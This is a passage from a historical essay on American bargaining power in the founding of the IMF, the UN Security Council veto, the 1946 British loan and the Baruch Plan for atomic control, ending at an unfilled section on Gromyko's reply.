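The House passed the Bretton Woods Agreements Act by 345 votes to 18 in June 1945, and the Senate passed it by 61 to 16 in July. The act forbade the president to accept a change in the American quota, the dollar's par value or the Articles without Congress's approval. This gave Congress control over much of the veto that other governments had agreed to give the United States.

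British ministers had to make almost the opposite case. Many members of Parliament blamed the gold standard for the unemployment of the 1920s and feared its return. In May 1944 Keynes told the House of Lords that the plan was the exact opposite of a gold standard, because Britain could set its own interest rates and alter its exchange rate. In Washington, White's Treasury could point to a dollar fixed in gold. Both descriptions were partly right, since the Articles tied currencies to gold but allowed governments to change the rate.

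The House of Commons did not vote until December 1945. By then Lend-Lease had ended and Washington had made British membership a condition of its new loan. The Commons approved the package by 345 to 98, and many Conservatives abstained. ["The World and Japan" Database's text of the Articles](S2) dates their entry into force to 27 December, four days before the list closed.

### The Soviet refusal

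The Soviet delegation had bargained seriously. Washington first had in mind a quota of about $800 million for Moscow, then raised it to $1.2 billion. Several other provisions suited the Soviet Union. A member could change its par value freely if this did not affect other members' international transactions, a condition the Soviet Union met because the state controlled all its trade. For five years, countries that had been occupied could exclude newly mined gold when calculating what they owed the Fund. The Fund could not publish reports calling for changes in the basic structure of a member's economy.

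Joining would still have required Moscow to disclose its gold holdings, gold production and foreign trade, which it treated as state secrets. In return it could have drawn about $300 million a year. Some Soviet officials favoured joining. Standpoint's *The Moneybags and the Brains* notes that White wanted a low-interest loan to the Soviet Union in 1945, but it did not go ahead. According to a Soviet foreign ministry memorandum from that December, which historians published in the 1990s, joining without such a loan would look like weakness under American pressure. The deadline passed without the Soviet Union joining.

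Secrecy and pride seem to have kept the Soviet Union out more than any particular rule did, though little record of Stalin's own reasoning survives. If all the other countries had joined, the Soviet absence would have raised the American share of the votes from 28 to 32 per cent. It also made India one of the five largest members, each of which appointed its own director.

### American leverage or a wider bargain

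The economist Benn Steil, in *The Battle of Bretton Woods* (2013), presents the conference as a contest between White and Keynes in which the American government used British insolvency to replace sterling with the dollar. In its review of the book, Standpoint goes further and says that the Americans imposed their vision on all the countries present. The political scientist Eric Helleiner objects to this focus on two countries. In *Forgotten Foundations of Bretton Woods* (2014), he traces the American plans partly to Washington's financial cooperation with Latin America before and during the war. He argues that officials from Latin America, China and India helped make economic development one of the aims of the settlement.

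The early drafts support Helleiner on one point. Keynes wanted London and Washington to write the charter themselves and avoid the "delays and confused counsels of an international conference". Under his plan, the founder states might have been able to outvote everyone else for five years. In May 1942 White was already preparing an agenda for a conference of Allied finance ministers, according to an index of Treasury papers in FRASER, the Federal Reserve's digital archive. A draft in the same archive, apparently by White, warned that rich countries would damage their own prosperity if they ignored poorer ones. The 19 Latin American republics later received two of the Fund's 12 directors, although they had less than 6 per cent of the quotas.

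The poorer countries did much less well on money and votes. White's August 1943 draft gave each member 100 votes plus one for every million dollars of its quota. With 44 members and a fund of $5 billion, the votes given equally to every member would have made up 47 per cent of the total. Under the Articles they made up 11 per cent. Mexico asked for a monetary role for silver and got a recommendation for further study. India wanted help with the large sums that Britain owed it from the war, but the Articles excluded war debts. Richer small states fared no better. According to the New Zealand Government, the conference turned down both an Australian proposal for a joint pledge on employment and New Zealand's objection to charging temporary borrowers.

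Helleiner is persuasive about where some of the aims came from, and Steil about who controlled the money. But Steil's account of American leverage fits December 1945 better than July 1944. At the conference, Britain still had Lend-Lease and could put off its decision, and it obtained a flexible exchange rate and an open-ended transition. Washington could press much harder once Britain needed a loan.

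## The United Nations Charter, 1944–45: the veto and the smaller states

A month after the Bretton Woods conference closed, American, British and Soviet officials met at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, to plan a new world organisation. Money mattered less in these talks because nobody was asking for a loan, but the United States could withhold its membership. It had never joined the League of Nations, founded by the victors of the First World War in 1919, and many governments thought its absence had helped to ruin the League.

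### Dumbarton Oaks and Yalta

The United Nations' *Origin and Evolution* reprints the Dumbarton Oaks plan. Every member would have one vote in a General Assembly, which could discuss questions of peace but do little about them. A Security Council of eleven members would have the main responsibility for keeping the peace, and all UN members would have to carry out its decisions. The United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, China and, "in due course", France would have permanent seats. The Assembly would elect the other six members for two-year terms.

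The planners agreed that each permanent member should be able to veto the use of force, but not on whether a permanent member should vote on a dispute to which it was a party. The Americans and British thought it should not, but the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, insisted that it should, so the draft left the voting rule blank. Gromyko also asked for a separate seat for each of the sixteen Soviet republics. Roosevelt was so alarmed that he told his officials to keep the request secret.

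Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the questions of the veto and extra Soviet seats at Yalta in February 1945. Stalin accepted an American compromise under which a party to a dispute abstains while the Security Council seeks a peaceful settlement, but may vote when the Council considers sanctions or force. He reduced his demand for extra seats to two, for Ukraine and Byelorussia, which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to support. Roosevelt obtained a promise that he could ask for two extra American votes. After a newspaper revealed the arrangement in March, the United States dropped its own claim but still supported the two Soviet seats.

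The Yalta communiqué set the founding conference for 25 April in San Francisco, and only states that had declared war on Germany or Japan by 1 March could attend. Eleven governments, including those of Chile, Turkey and Egypt, joined the wartime alliance between 7 February and 1 March, largely to qualify.

At San Francisco, the Latin American delegations would support the extra Soviet seats for Ukraine and Byelorussia only if the conference also admitted Argentina, which had been friendly to Germany and had declared war too late to be invited. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, objected that Poland still had no invitation. The sponsoring governments had not invited it because they did not all recognise its Soviet-backed government. On 30 April the conference admitted Argentina and the two Soviet republics, and sent Poland a message of sympathy. The twenty Latin American republics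 now made up two fifths of the conference, and most of them usually voted with Washington.

### What a permanent member could block

The Yalta formula became Article 27 of the Charter. Any seven of the Council's eleven members could decide procedural matters, but all other decisions needed seven votes that included those of all five permanent members.

| Decision | Could one permanent member block it in 1945? |
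|---|---|
| Putting a dispute on the agenda, discussing it, inviting other states to speak | No |
| Investigating a dispute or recommending a settlement | Yes, unless it was a party to the dispute |
| Ordering sanctions or force | Yes, even if the action was against itself |
| Recommending a new member or a Secretary-General | Yes |
| Amending the Charter | Yes, by refusing to ratify the amendment |

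On 7 June 1945 the four sponsoring governments defended giving permanent members a veto even over investigations. They argued that an investigation could begin a "chain of events" leading to the use of force. Once the Council had investigated a dispute and found it dangerous, they said, it would have a duty to go further, so a permanent member had to be able to block the investigation itself.

They also claimed that they were asking for nothing new. Almost every substantive decision of the League's council had required unanimity, so every member had a veto. Under the Yalta formula the small states on the Council lost theirs, though five of the six elected members could still block a decision together. The comparison is fair but incomplete. The League's council could only recommend military action, while the new Council could give orders that states without individual vetoes would have to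 obey.

The statement added that if members disagreed about whether a question was procedural, the permanent members could veto that decision too. The sponsors thought such disagreements unlikely. But in June 1946, when the Council was discussing Franco's Spain, Gromyko vetoed a resolution to keep the subject on the agenda. According to Time's *U.N. Birthday*, the Council then voted eight to two that he could not veto the resolution, and he vetoed that decision too.

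### The memory of 1919

The United States wanted the veto as much as the Soviet Union did. Cordell Hull, Roosevelt's secretary of state until November 1944, later wrote that the United States would not have stayed in the organisation for a day without it. American officials reasoned that if the Security Council ordered action against a great power, it would start a world war. They also wanted the veto because the Charter, as a treaty, needed two thirds of the votes in the Senate.

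Woodrow Wilson had taken no senator with him to Paris in 1919, and he made the League's founding document, the Covenant, part of the peace treaty with Germany. Article 10 of the Covenant obliged members to protect one another's territory. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican leader, wanted a reservation stating that Congress would decide in each case whether to send troops. In November 1919 the Senate rejected the treaty both with Lodge's reservations, by 55 votes to 39, and without them, by 53 to 38. In March 1920 senators voted 49 to 35 for a version with reservations, seven votes short of the two thirds needed for ratification.

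Roosevelt took a very different approach from Wilson's. From the spring of 1944 Hull showed drafts to a group of senators from both parties. The delegation to San Francisco included the Democrat Tom Connally, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, and Arthur Vandenberg, its most influential Republican. The State Department invited 42 private organisations to send consultants. The Charter was separate from any peace treaty. When Roosevelt died on 12 April, Truman kept the delegation and the conference's opening date.

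The Charter gave the Senate most of what Lodge had asked for. The veto meant no foreign majority could send Americans to war. Article 43 let the Council call on a member's forces only under a separate agreement, which that member had to ratify by its own constitutional procedure. New Zealand proposed a collective pledge to resist aggression, much like the League's Article 10. The proposal attracted considerable support but not the two-thirds majority it needed.

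### The revolt at San Francisco

Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, became the best-known opponent of the veto. Dee, in *Dr H.V. Evatt and the Negotiation of the United Nations Charter*, counts about twenty delegations that wanted to restrict it, and credits Evatt's prominence to his enthusiasm for committee work and his willingness to talk to reporters when the great powers would not. Evatt accepted a veto on sanctions and the use of force because the great powers would have to do the fighting, but he objected to what he called "a veto on a talking match".

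At first nobody knew exactly what the veto covered. In mid-May New Zealand asked the sponsors to explain. *Forde and Evatt to Chifley* (1945), a cable from the two Australian ministers at the conference to their acting prime minister, reported that only Britain was willing to answer. Its delegate, Alexander Cadogan, gave his personal opinion that no state could veto an investigation. Other delegations then sent the sponsors 23 written questions.

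The answers exposed a split among the great powers. On 1 June the Soviet delegation claimed that the veto applied even to discussing a dispute, which the American delegates refused to accept. Harry Hopkins, a former aide to Roosevelt whom Truman had sent to Moscow, raised the issue with Stalin, who overruled Molotov. The deadlock ended on 7 June "with a suddenness that was almost startling", according to Official News Service's *Sudden Break*. Britain had meanwhile given up Cadogan's reading, so the agreed statement allowed a veto on investigations. Dee lists free discussion among Evatt's few gains on the veto, but the American refusal probably did more to secure it.

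Evatt still pressed for a vote on his amendment, which would have removed the veto from all peaceful settlement of disputes. He expected to lose, and predicted in *Evatt to Chifley* (1945) on 11 June that "under great pressure most countries will yield and hope for improvement in the future". Connally told the smaller states they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but would have to add that they had torn up the Charter. By his own account, he then ripped up a copy in front of them.

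The amendment failed by 20 votes to 10. Evatt reported 15 abstentions and 5 absences, and found it encouraging that Belgium, Canada and India had abstained after declaring support for his general position. The committee then adopted the Yalta formula by 30 votes to 2, again with 15 abstentions.

The conference decided all matters of substance by two thirds of the votes cast. Even if every abstainer had supported Evatt's amendment, it would have failed, with 25 votes out of 45. The Yalta formula also needed two thirds, and if fourteen of the fifteen abstainers had voted against it, it would have failed with 30 votes out of 46, or 65 per cent. Although the smaller states could not limit the veto, they could have blocked it. They chose not to because without it they would have had no organisation, or one that the United States and the Soviet Union did not join.

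Evatt later described the lobbying to a Harvard audience, saying that there were "plenty of hatchet-men around the committees" (Harvard Crimson, *Evatt Calls Veto Power Dangerous*, 1947). When the Assembly debated the veto in 1946, several Latin American delegates resented the suggestion that pressure had led them to abstain. Both accounts may be true, since a government that wanted the United States in the organisation didn't need much pressure.

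Washington also had information that the other delegations lacked. Schlesinger (1995), in *Cryptanalysis for Peacetime*, used declassified intercepts to argue that American codebreakers were reading other governments' diplomatic cables, above all French and Latin American ones, and that this helped Washington to get the organisation it wanted. Such intercepts show how far a delegation's instructions allow it to retreat. In the loan example, the lender would learn from them that the borrower will accept conditions of up to 30, but the limit would stay the same. The intercepts didn't help with the Soviet Union, the hardest partner, because American analysts had not yet broken its diplomatic ciphers. They can hardly have been decisive on the veto, since Evatt could predict the result without them.

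### What the smaller states got instead

Evatt had more success in widening what the General Assembly could discuss. At Dumbarton Oaks the great powers had wanted to confine it largely to general principles. He first proposed that it be able to discuss anything affecting international relations, but the great powers feared this would let majorities interfere in their domestic affairs. He then changed the wording to anything "within the scope" of the Charter, which itself forbids such interference. According to Dee, Evatt overcame the remaining Soviet objections by presenting three versions and demanding that the great powers accept one. American support also helped.

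The result was Article 10, under which the Assembly may discuss anything the Charter covers and make recommendations about it. It may not make recommendations on a dispute that the Council is dealing with unless the Council asks. Evatt had tried and failed to let three quarters of the Assembly take over a dispute if the Council was deadlocked. The Council got around the restriction in September 1947, after a Soviet veto blocked an American request that the Assembly make recommendations on fighting along Greece's northern border. It removed the question from its agenda, a procedural decision that could not be vetoed, and this left the Assembly free to act.

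The right of self-defence in Article 51 began as a Latin American demand. In March 1945 the American republics agreed in Mexico City to treat an attack on one of them as an attack on all. But under the Dumbarton Oaks plan no regional group could use force without the Council's permission, so a Soviet veto could have stopped them from helping one another. Vandenberg warned that the Senate would not accept this. Australia was also worried, because the war had brought the first attacks on its soil. According to Dee, the British delegation supplied the formula that the conference adopted.

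Article 51 preserves the right of "individual or collective self-defence" after an armed attack until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. States must report their actions to the Council but don't need its permission first. If a veto stops the Council from taking measures, they can continue to defend themselves. Governments later based the North Atlantic Treaty on this article.

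The smaller states gained much less from the promise of a review conference. Evatt wanted two successive Assemblies to be able to amend the Charter by a two-thirds vote, with the agreement of only three permanent members. Neither Moscow nor Washington would accept that, and Dee notes that the Americans could not let others rewrite a document the Senate had approved. Under Article 109, two thirds of the Assembly and any seven Council members could call a conference to review the Charter. If none had met within ten years, a simple majority of the Assembly would be enough, with the same seven Council votes. But every permanent member would still have to ratify any changes. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold a conference at a suitable time, but has never set a date.

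In *Evatt to Makin* (1945), Evatt claimed success for 26 of Australia's 38 amendments. His count includes amendments that other changes had made unnecessary, so it overstates Australian influence. But Australia did make several real gains, including a commitment to promote full employment, which American delegates had resisted.

The US Navy wanted to keep the Pacific islands it had taken from Japan. Washington protected this interest through a Charter provision that let a state administer such territory as a "strategic area" under the Security Council, where the United States had a veto, instead of under the General Assembly.

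### Eighty-nine votes to two

Truman presented the Charter to the Senate on 2 July 1945. Some senators still worried about Article 43, and he promised from the Potsdam conference to submit any agreement on American forces to both houses of Congress. On 28 July the Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. The United States deposited its ratification on 8 August, before any other permanent member. The Charter took effect on 24 October, when the Soviet Union deposited its ratification.

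The Senate had given up very little. The Council could not order American troops into action or impose sanctions without American consent, and the other members could not change these rules on their own. No government ever concluded an agreement under Article 43, so the Council never had forces of its own.

### Whether the veto is self-binding

The Charter appears to support Schweller's objection that institutions bind only the weak, since the five strongest members used the veto to exempt themselves. The United States could be outvoted on most questions in the International Monetary Fund, but in the Security Council only on procedure and on the peaceful settlement of disputes to which it was a party. It was apparently more willing to risk being outvoted on currencies than on war.

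But the American veto came with four others, and these did restrict Washington. In the early years the United States could usually find seven votes in the Council, so it would often have won under the simple majority that Evatt preferred. Moscow cast nearly all the vetoes of the first quarter-century, and Washington did not cast one until 1970. The Soviet veto therefore hindered the United States more than the American veto protected it. Still, this was hardly the exchange that Ikenberry describes, because the weaker states had asked for fewer vetoes, and Moscow had a veto because it would not have joined without one.

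Later American behaviour suggests that Washington would not promise to limit its own veto while Moscow kept a full one. In December 1946 the Assembly adopted an Australian resolution on the veto by 36 votes to 6, with only the Soviet bloc against, according to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946). The resolution was only advisory, and the committee that the Council asked to study it made no recommendations. At the Assembly's third session, in 1948–49, another proposal asked the permanent members to use the veto only on enforcement, which had been Evatt's position in 1945. The American delegate opposed it because the permanent members had not all agreed, and it lost by 22 votes to 9.

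The rule that the veto did not apply to procedural matters held at least once. In September 1950, during the Korean War, Ecuador proposed inviting communist China to a Council debate on Taiwan. The United Nations' *Article 27* records the vote as seven to three, with two permanent members against. These were the United States and Nationalist China. The Nationalists claimed a veto, but American diplomats agreed that the matter was procedural and accepted defeat. A delegation from Beijing spoke in the Council that November, when Chinese and American soldiers were fighting each other in Korea.

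## The loan to Britain, 1945–47

American officials began bargaining over Britain's postwar trade more than three years before Britain asked for a loan. Under Lend-Lease, which Congress approved in 1941, the United States supplied its allies without asking for cash and left repayment for later. In February 1942 the American and British governments signed a Mutual Aid Agreement that settled some of the terms of repayment. In Article VII they promised "agreed action" to end discrimination in international commerce and to lower tariffs.

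The main American target was imperial preference, the lower tariffs that Britain and the dominions had charged on one another's goods since the 1932 Ottawa conference. Churchill had protected these tariffs in the Atlantic Charter, the statement of war aims he and Roosevelt issued in 1941, with a phrase about existing obligations. Article VII had no such exception, but the political economist Peter Burnham (1992), in *Re-evaluating the Washington Loan Agreement*, points out that it only set a goal of agreeing to end discrimination, so American officials still needed a firm commitment.

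Truman ended Lend-Lease in August 1945, within days of Japan's surrender. Congress had voted the money for fighting the war, and that probably mattered more to him than gaining an advantage over Britain. The UK government's *What's the Context?* (2020) describes the decision as a shock to the new Labour government, which had expensive plans at home and was also paying for a zone of occupied Germany.

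### Keynes's forecast

In *Our Overseas Financial Prospects*, Keynes (1945) told ministers on 13 August that Britain would need about $5 billion from the United States even if its exports recovered quickly. He advised them to refuse interest and fixed repayments because he was not confident that Britain could meet them. He expected the Americans to insist on their aims for trade and currency, and he wanted to use Article VII as an argument for aid, since without dollars Britain could not afford to stop discriminating against American goods.

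Keynes also said that without help Britain would have to withdraw suddenly from commitments abroad, seek charity from the dominions and accept greater austerity than at any time in the war. He called this "a financial Dunkirk", though he thought Britain would probably have overcome most of the difficulties after five years. Britain could therefore refuse the loan, but refusal was very unattractive to a government that had just won an election by promising better times. Keynes predicted that "we shall in the end accept the best terms we can get", and that this might lead to trouble later.

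### What $3.75 billion cost

Keynes led the British team that went to Washington in September, hoping for $5 billion to $6 billion as a gift or an interest-free loan. By mid-October the Americans had decided to charge 2 per cent interest, enough to cover what the US government paid to borrow.

The American departments disagreed about how hard to bargain. According to the Federal Reserve's account of the talks, the State Department was ready to lend more, on easier terms, in return for firm promises on trade and currency. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve wanted the same promises but bargained harder over the loan's size and terms. State favoured a loan of about $4 billion and the Treasury $3.5 billion. Truman chose $3.75 billion.

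| | What Britain sought | What it obtained |
|---|---|---|
| New money | $5–6 billion | $3.75 billion |
| Charge | None | 2 per cent over 50 years, after five free years |
| Relief in bad years | Postponement of interest and principal | Cancellation of that year's interest only |
| Convertible sterling | No fixed date | One year after the agreement took effect |
| An end to quotas that discriminated against American goods | No fixed date | By the end of 1946 |
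| Repayment of Britain's wartime debts to other countries | No American limit | No American limit |

Britain also agreed to pay $650 million, on the same terms, for surplus American property and the last Lend-Lease supplies. Washington wrote off most of its other Lend-Lease claims. Collado (1945), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Winant)*, reported that the British "appeared very pleased" with the total of $4.4 billion, because they had last asked for $4.5 billion.

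The British had earlier proposed taking $5 billion, $2 billion as a gift and the rest as a loan with interest. That would have cost about $95 million a year, just under their stated limit of $100 million. The Americans objected, with reason, that this amounted to an interest-free loan of $5 billion, which would cost $100 million a year if repaid in fifty equal instalments. The final terms cost Britain about $140 million a year from 1951. If Britain had borrowed everything at the start, the five interest-free years would have reduced the effective interest rate to about 1.6 per cent. That was a low rate, but Keynes had told ministers to refuse this kind of obligation.

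The two sides negotiated at length over relief for Britain in bad years. The Americans wanted Britain to qualify only if its overseas income and its reserves were both low, but the British resisted any exact test of reserves. The final terms allowed Britain to cancel a year's interest if its average overseas income over five years would not pay for its pre-war volume of imports, and if Britain itself judged that its reserves made this necessary.

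The Americans also gave way on Britain's wartime debts. Britain had bought supplies on credit from India, Egypt and other countries, and owed them about $14 billion in sterling balances, which were deposits and securities held in London. Marriner Eccles, chairman of the Federal Reserve, wanted to cap annual repayments so that American money would not go to Britain's earlier creditors. The British called a cap "unconstitutional", and the other American departments outvoted Eccles.

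### The promise to convert sterling

Most of these creditors belonged to the sterling area, a group of mainly Commonwealth and colonial countries that pooled their dollars in London. An Indian exporter who earned dollars had to exchange them for pounds, and officials rationed the dollars available for American goods. An American manufacturer might therefore lose an order in Bombay to a British rival that charged more. If sterling became convertible, Indian importers could exchange newly earned pounds for dollars to buy American goods.

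On 7 November the British offered to make the sterling area's current earnings convertible by the end of 1946, provided that American aid was large enough. American officials wanted the promise to cover pounds earned by all countries and to take effect by June 1946, but later accepted the end of the year. When the British asked to drop the date altogether, the two sides compromised on one year after the agreement took effect.

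Pounds earned by countries outside the sterling area, such as Belgium and Argentina, caused a more serious dispute. The British wanted to keep the open-ended transition period they had won at Bretton Woods. The Americans replied that ending Britain's bilateral payment agreements in Europe and Latin America was one of their main reasons for lending, and that Congress would otherwise reject the loan. The British protested until the morning of the announcement, then gave in. Convertibility could be delayed only "in exceptional cases" and by mutual agreement.

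The rule on import quotas limited Britain's ability to deal with a dollar shortage. If Britain imported less American fruit to save dollars, it would also have to import less fruit from countries that accepted pounds. Imperial preference was a matter of tariffs. Britain promised only to negotiate about it, and did so in the tariff talks at Geneva in 1947, although the UK government's history says that Britain had to abandon it.

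Some British ministers wanted to refuse the loan and wait for a better offer. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, persuaded the Cabinet to accept, mainly because he wanted to stay close to the United States. The chancellor of the exchequer, Hugh Dalton, told the Commons that the talks had nearly broken down over convertibility. MPs still approved the agreement.

### 46 votes to 34

The loan met much more opposition in Congress than the Bretton Woods agreements had. The administration first presented it as good business, because it would open the sterling area to American exporters and help Britain keep buying American goods. Opponents, including Taft, thought the terms too generous and feared that other countries would ask for the same. Some disliked paying for a socialist government's programme. British limits on Jewish immigration to Palestine further reduced support for the loan, especially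 among members from New York.

As relations with Moscow worsened in the spring of 1946, supporters increasingly warned that without the loan Britain and western Europe might drift towards the Soviet Union. Vandenberg came out in favour in April, and on 10 May the Senate approved the loan by 46 votes to 34. Before the House voted in July, Speaker Sam Rayburn said he did not want western Europe pushed "toward an ideology that I despise". The House approved the loan by 219 votes to 155, and Truman signed it on 15 July.

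The American negotiators were evidently not bluffing when they cited Congress. But the argument that probably decided the vote had little to do with convertibility, so Congress might have accepted a later date for it, though neither side could have known this in November 1945. Leffler's account fits the order of events, since Washington set demanding terms before fear of Soviet influence became its best argument for lending.

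### From $75 million a week to $237 million

Britain had drawn only about $600 million by the end of 1946, but then began to draw much faster. Douglas (1947), in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, reported that Dalton blamed this on higher American prices, Europe's slow recovery and the winter's crises. American calculations in May still showed no serious problem. By late June the British were forecasting an average loss of $60 million a week, although they were already losing $80 million. Clayton and Douglas (1947) warned that at that rate the American credit would run out by the end of the year.

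Britain made sterling convertible in stages, through separate agreements with Argentina in October 1946, with Portugal, Belgium and the Netherlands in February 1947, and with other countries later. When the general obligation took effect on 15 July 1947, the US Treasury secretary, John Snyder, allowed two more months for 14 countries, including France and the Soviet Union.

In October Dalton gave the Commons the following figures, which appear in Hansard (1947), the record of parliamentary debates.

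| Period in 1947 | Average loss of gold and dollars per week |
|---|---|
| April to June | $75 million |
| Four weeks of July | $115 million |
| Four weeks to 23 August | $150 million |
| Last full week before suspension | $237 million |
| Weeks before 24 October | about $70 million |

The run was worst near its end. If the last full week ended on 16 August, the other three weeks in that four-week period averaged $121 million, only slightly more than in July. Hansard records that on 29 July Dalton saw no substantial change since convertibility began. According to *The British Chargé (Balfour) to the Secretary of State* (Balfour, 1947), London asked for immediate high-level talks in the first days of August. It announced emergency economic measures on 6 August. A week later, in *Attlee to Chifley* (1947), Attlee told the Australian prime minister that Britain's position had worsened much faster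 than expected.

Convertibility exposed Britain's reserves to other countries' dollar shortages. A Belgian firm that sold steel to Britain earned pounds, which its bank could now exchange in London for dollars to pay for American wheat. Belgium and its colonies added £21.6 million to their sterling holdings in the first half of 1947, then reduced them by £23.2 million in July and August. Dalton said that holders needed dollars and also doubted how long Britain could go on converting. That doubt made the withdrawals worse, as in a bank run, because each holder wanted to convert before the dollars were gone.

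Even so, these conversions made up a minority of the losses. Figures Dalton supplied to Hansard in November show that countries with convertibility agreements turned about £75 million, or $300 million, into dollars between 1 July and 20 August. Britain's total losses over roughly the same period were about $1,060 million. At the spring rates, conversions would have been about $240 million lower and total losses about $460 million lower, so the run accounts for about half of the increase in losses. This estimate is rough, since the figures leave out countries such as France and do not subtract dollars Britain received.

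Most of the money went on goods. Between the middle of 1946 and the suspension, Britain and the rest of the sterling area spent a net $3,115 million. Britain's own purchases in the Americas accounted for $2,310 million of this, and those of other sterling countries for $620 million. Britain spent $1.8 billion in the United States, before subtracting its earnings there. Some 13 per cent of that, about $234 million, went on keeping Germans alive, and 4 per cent went on films. Eccles had been right about the danger that dollars would be used to repay wartime debts, but the amount was small, at no more than $200 million by Dalton's estimate.

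### The suspension

The Cabinet decided on 17 August to stop converting sterling and planned to inform Washington but not consult it. According to a Federal Reserve memorandum (Knapp 1947), on Monday 18 August Snyder asked Sir Wilfrid Eady, who led a British Treasury mission in Washington, for a short delay to find a solution within the agreement.

The agreement was difficult to read as allowing the suspension. American officials took "exceptional cases" to mean particular countries, and only Congress could grant general relief. The officials could describe the suspension as temporary, but they did not want to pay out more of the loan while the suspension's legality was in doubt. If they froze the money themselves, they would seem to admit that Britain had broken the agreement. They therefore wanted Britain to stop drawing on the loan voluntarily, but the British at first refused.

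On Tuesday night the Americans made a final offer. Britain could promise to draw nothing beyond the sums it had already requested, and the two governments would publish friendly letters, or it could suspend convertibility on its own and receive nothing further, not even those sums. London accepted the first option by morning, and the governments published the letters that day, Wednesday 20 August. Convertibility had lasted five weeks, and $400 million of the loan remained undrawn.

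### Whether Washington had too much leverage or too little

Keynes's forecast supports the view that Washington used Britain's dependence to obtain terms that Britain could not keep. British negotiators had said they could not safely commit themselves on sterling earned outside the sterling area, and agreed only because they needed the money. But a later date for convertibility would not have solved the problem. At the spring rate of loss, the loan would have lasted about three weeks longer without the extra conversions, and thirty weeks longer if it had been $6 billion instead of $3.75 billion. Both governments had badly underestimated how long Britain and its trading partners would depend on American goods, and Britain was still losing about $70 million a week two months after the suspension.

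Burnham rejects what he calls the "capitulation thesis", which *The Washington Loan Agreement* (Burnham 1990) describes as the view that the British state accepted a subordinate place in a liberal alliance imposed by the United States. His 1992 article treats the loan as evidence of the limits of American power. Britain did abandon convertibility with little punishment, and it kept most of the money. In December Snyder released the last $400 million after clearing it with leaders in Congress, including Taft. Sterling did not become convertible again until the end of 1958.

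Washington also stopped insisting on the import rule. In late August, the N.Z. Press Association's *Non-Discrimination Clause In Abeyance* carried a Reuters report that the rule no longer applied in practice. Snyder denied any understanding about it, according to the Press' *Denial Given in Washington* (1947), but Knapp's memorandum from the same time records that the British had been assured of a "liberal interpretation".

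Burnham is right that the agreement did not make Britain a client state, but the outcome is weaker evidence that Washington lacked power. When Washington threatened to withhold the remaining money, London gave way overnight. Washington could have punished Britain further, but a British collapse would have damaged the trading system that the loan was meant to create. American leverage was enough to get Britain to sign the agreement, join the IMF and make a serious attempt at convertibility, but it could not produce the dollars that Britain needed to keep going. Under the Marshall Plan, Washington accepted European discrimination against American goods for several years. The repayment terms lasted far longer than those on trade and currency. Britain paid the final instalment in December 2006, six years later than scheduled, because it had postponed six payments.

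## The atomic monopoly and the Baruch Plan, 1946

On 14 June 1946, the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs. The financier Bernard Baruch made the offer to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, whose members were the eleven states on the Security Council and Canada.

The bomb gave Washington a different kind of leverage than the dollar did. Britain accepted conditions because it needed American money within months, but no government needed American bombs. Washington could only threaten to use them or promise to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode's lessons for later technologies such as AI, reports that James Byrnes, Truman's secretary of state, took a hard line until he saw that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with Moscow. In December 1945 he, Bevin and Molotov agreed to propose the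 UN Atomic Energy Commission.

### Why inspectors would not be enough

Byrnes asked Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, to chair a committee on American policy. The committee gave the work to a panel of five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. The other members were J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, and three company executives.

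The result was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), published in March 1946 and usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report. It rejected the popular idea of outlawing the bomb and sending inspectors to check. Plants that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would have to watch lawful plants for a change of purpose. One large plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors. Inspectors also could not look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. A government that suspected its neighbours of cheating would also have a reason to cheat first.

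The consultants wanted to take the dangerous work away from governments. An international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's supply of uranium, which every bomb required, and run all the plants that could turn it into bomb material. Governments and companies could still do research and generate power under licence. If anyone else ran a plant that could make bomb material, that alone would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to judge the owner's intentions.

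The Authority could not defend its plants against the host country's army. The consultants therefore proposed to spread the plants among several countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, others could do the same. This would give other countries time to respond, though a government could still build a bomb. Baruch estimated that they would have twelve months' warning, or less if the government had prepared in secret.

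The consultants said less about the transition to international control. The Authority had to begin with raw materials, but negotiators would settle most of the timetable. Acheson's committee stressed that the plan set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. If the plan broke down during the transition, Americans would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons".

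### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch, who was 75, refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report. He kept the Authority but left more of the mining and refining to private companies.

OSTI's *international control*, an official American history, describes enforcement as Baruch's one major change. The consultants had avoided the subject so as not to suggest mistrust of Moscow. He demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. His speech, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), also ruled out any veto to protect violators.

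A year earlier in San Francisco, American delegates had insisted on the veto. Washington would have lost little by giving it up on atomic matters, because it could usually find a majority in the Security Council, where Moscow had only one reliable ally, Poland. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought Baruch's demand to give it up was pointless, since a serious violation would break up the United Nations anyway. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, argued that after a violation the other signatories could go to war whether or not anyone had a veto. This is legally doubtful, because Article 51 of the Charter allows self-defence only after an armed attack, and building a bomb in secret is not an attack. In practice Wallace was probably right, since a great power would resist punishment with or without a vote. Baruch had staked the talks on a demand that Moscow was almost sure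 to refuse and that would have added little to anyone's safety.

Baruch also made the order of the stages an American condition, whereas the consultants had left it to negotiation. The Authority would survey uranium deposits early on, but the United States would stop making bombs only when the controls were in "effective operation" and governments had agreed on punishments. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could abandon the process after the survey and lose little. Much of that advantage was already in the March report, which also began with raw materials.

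### Gromyko's answer

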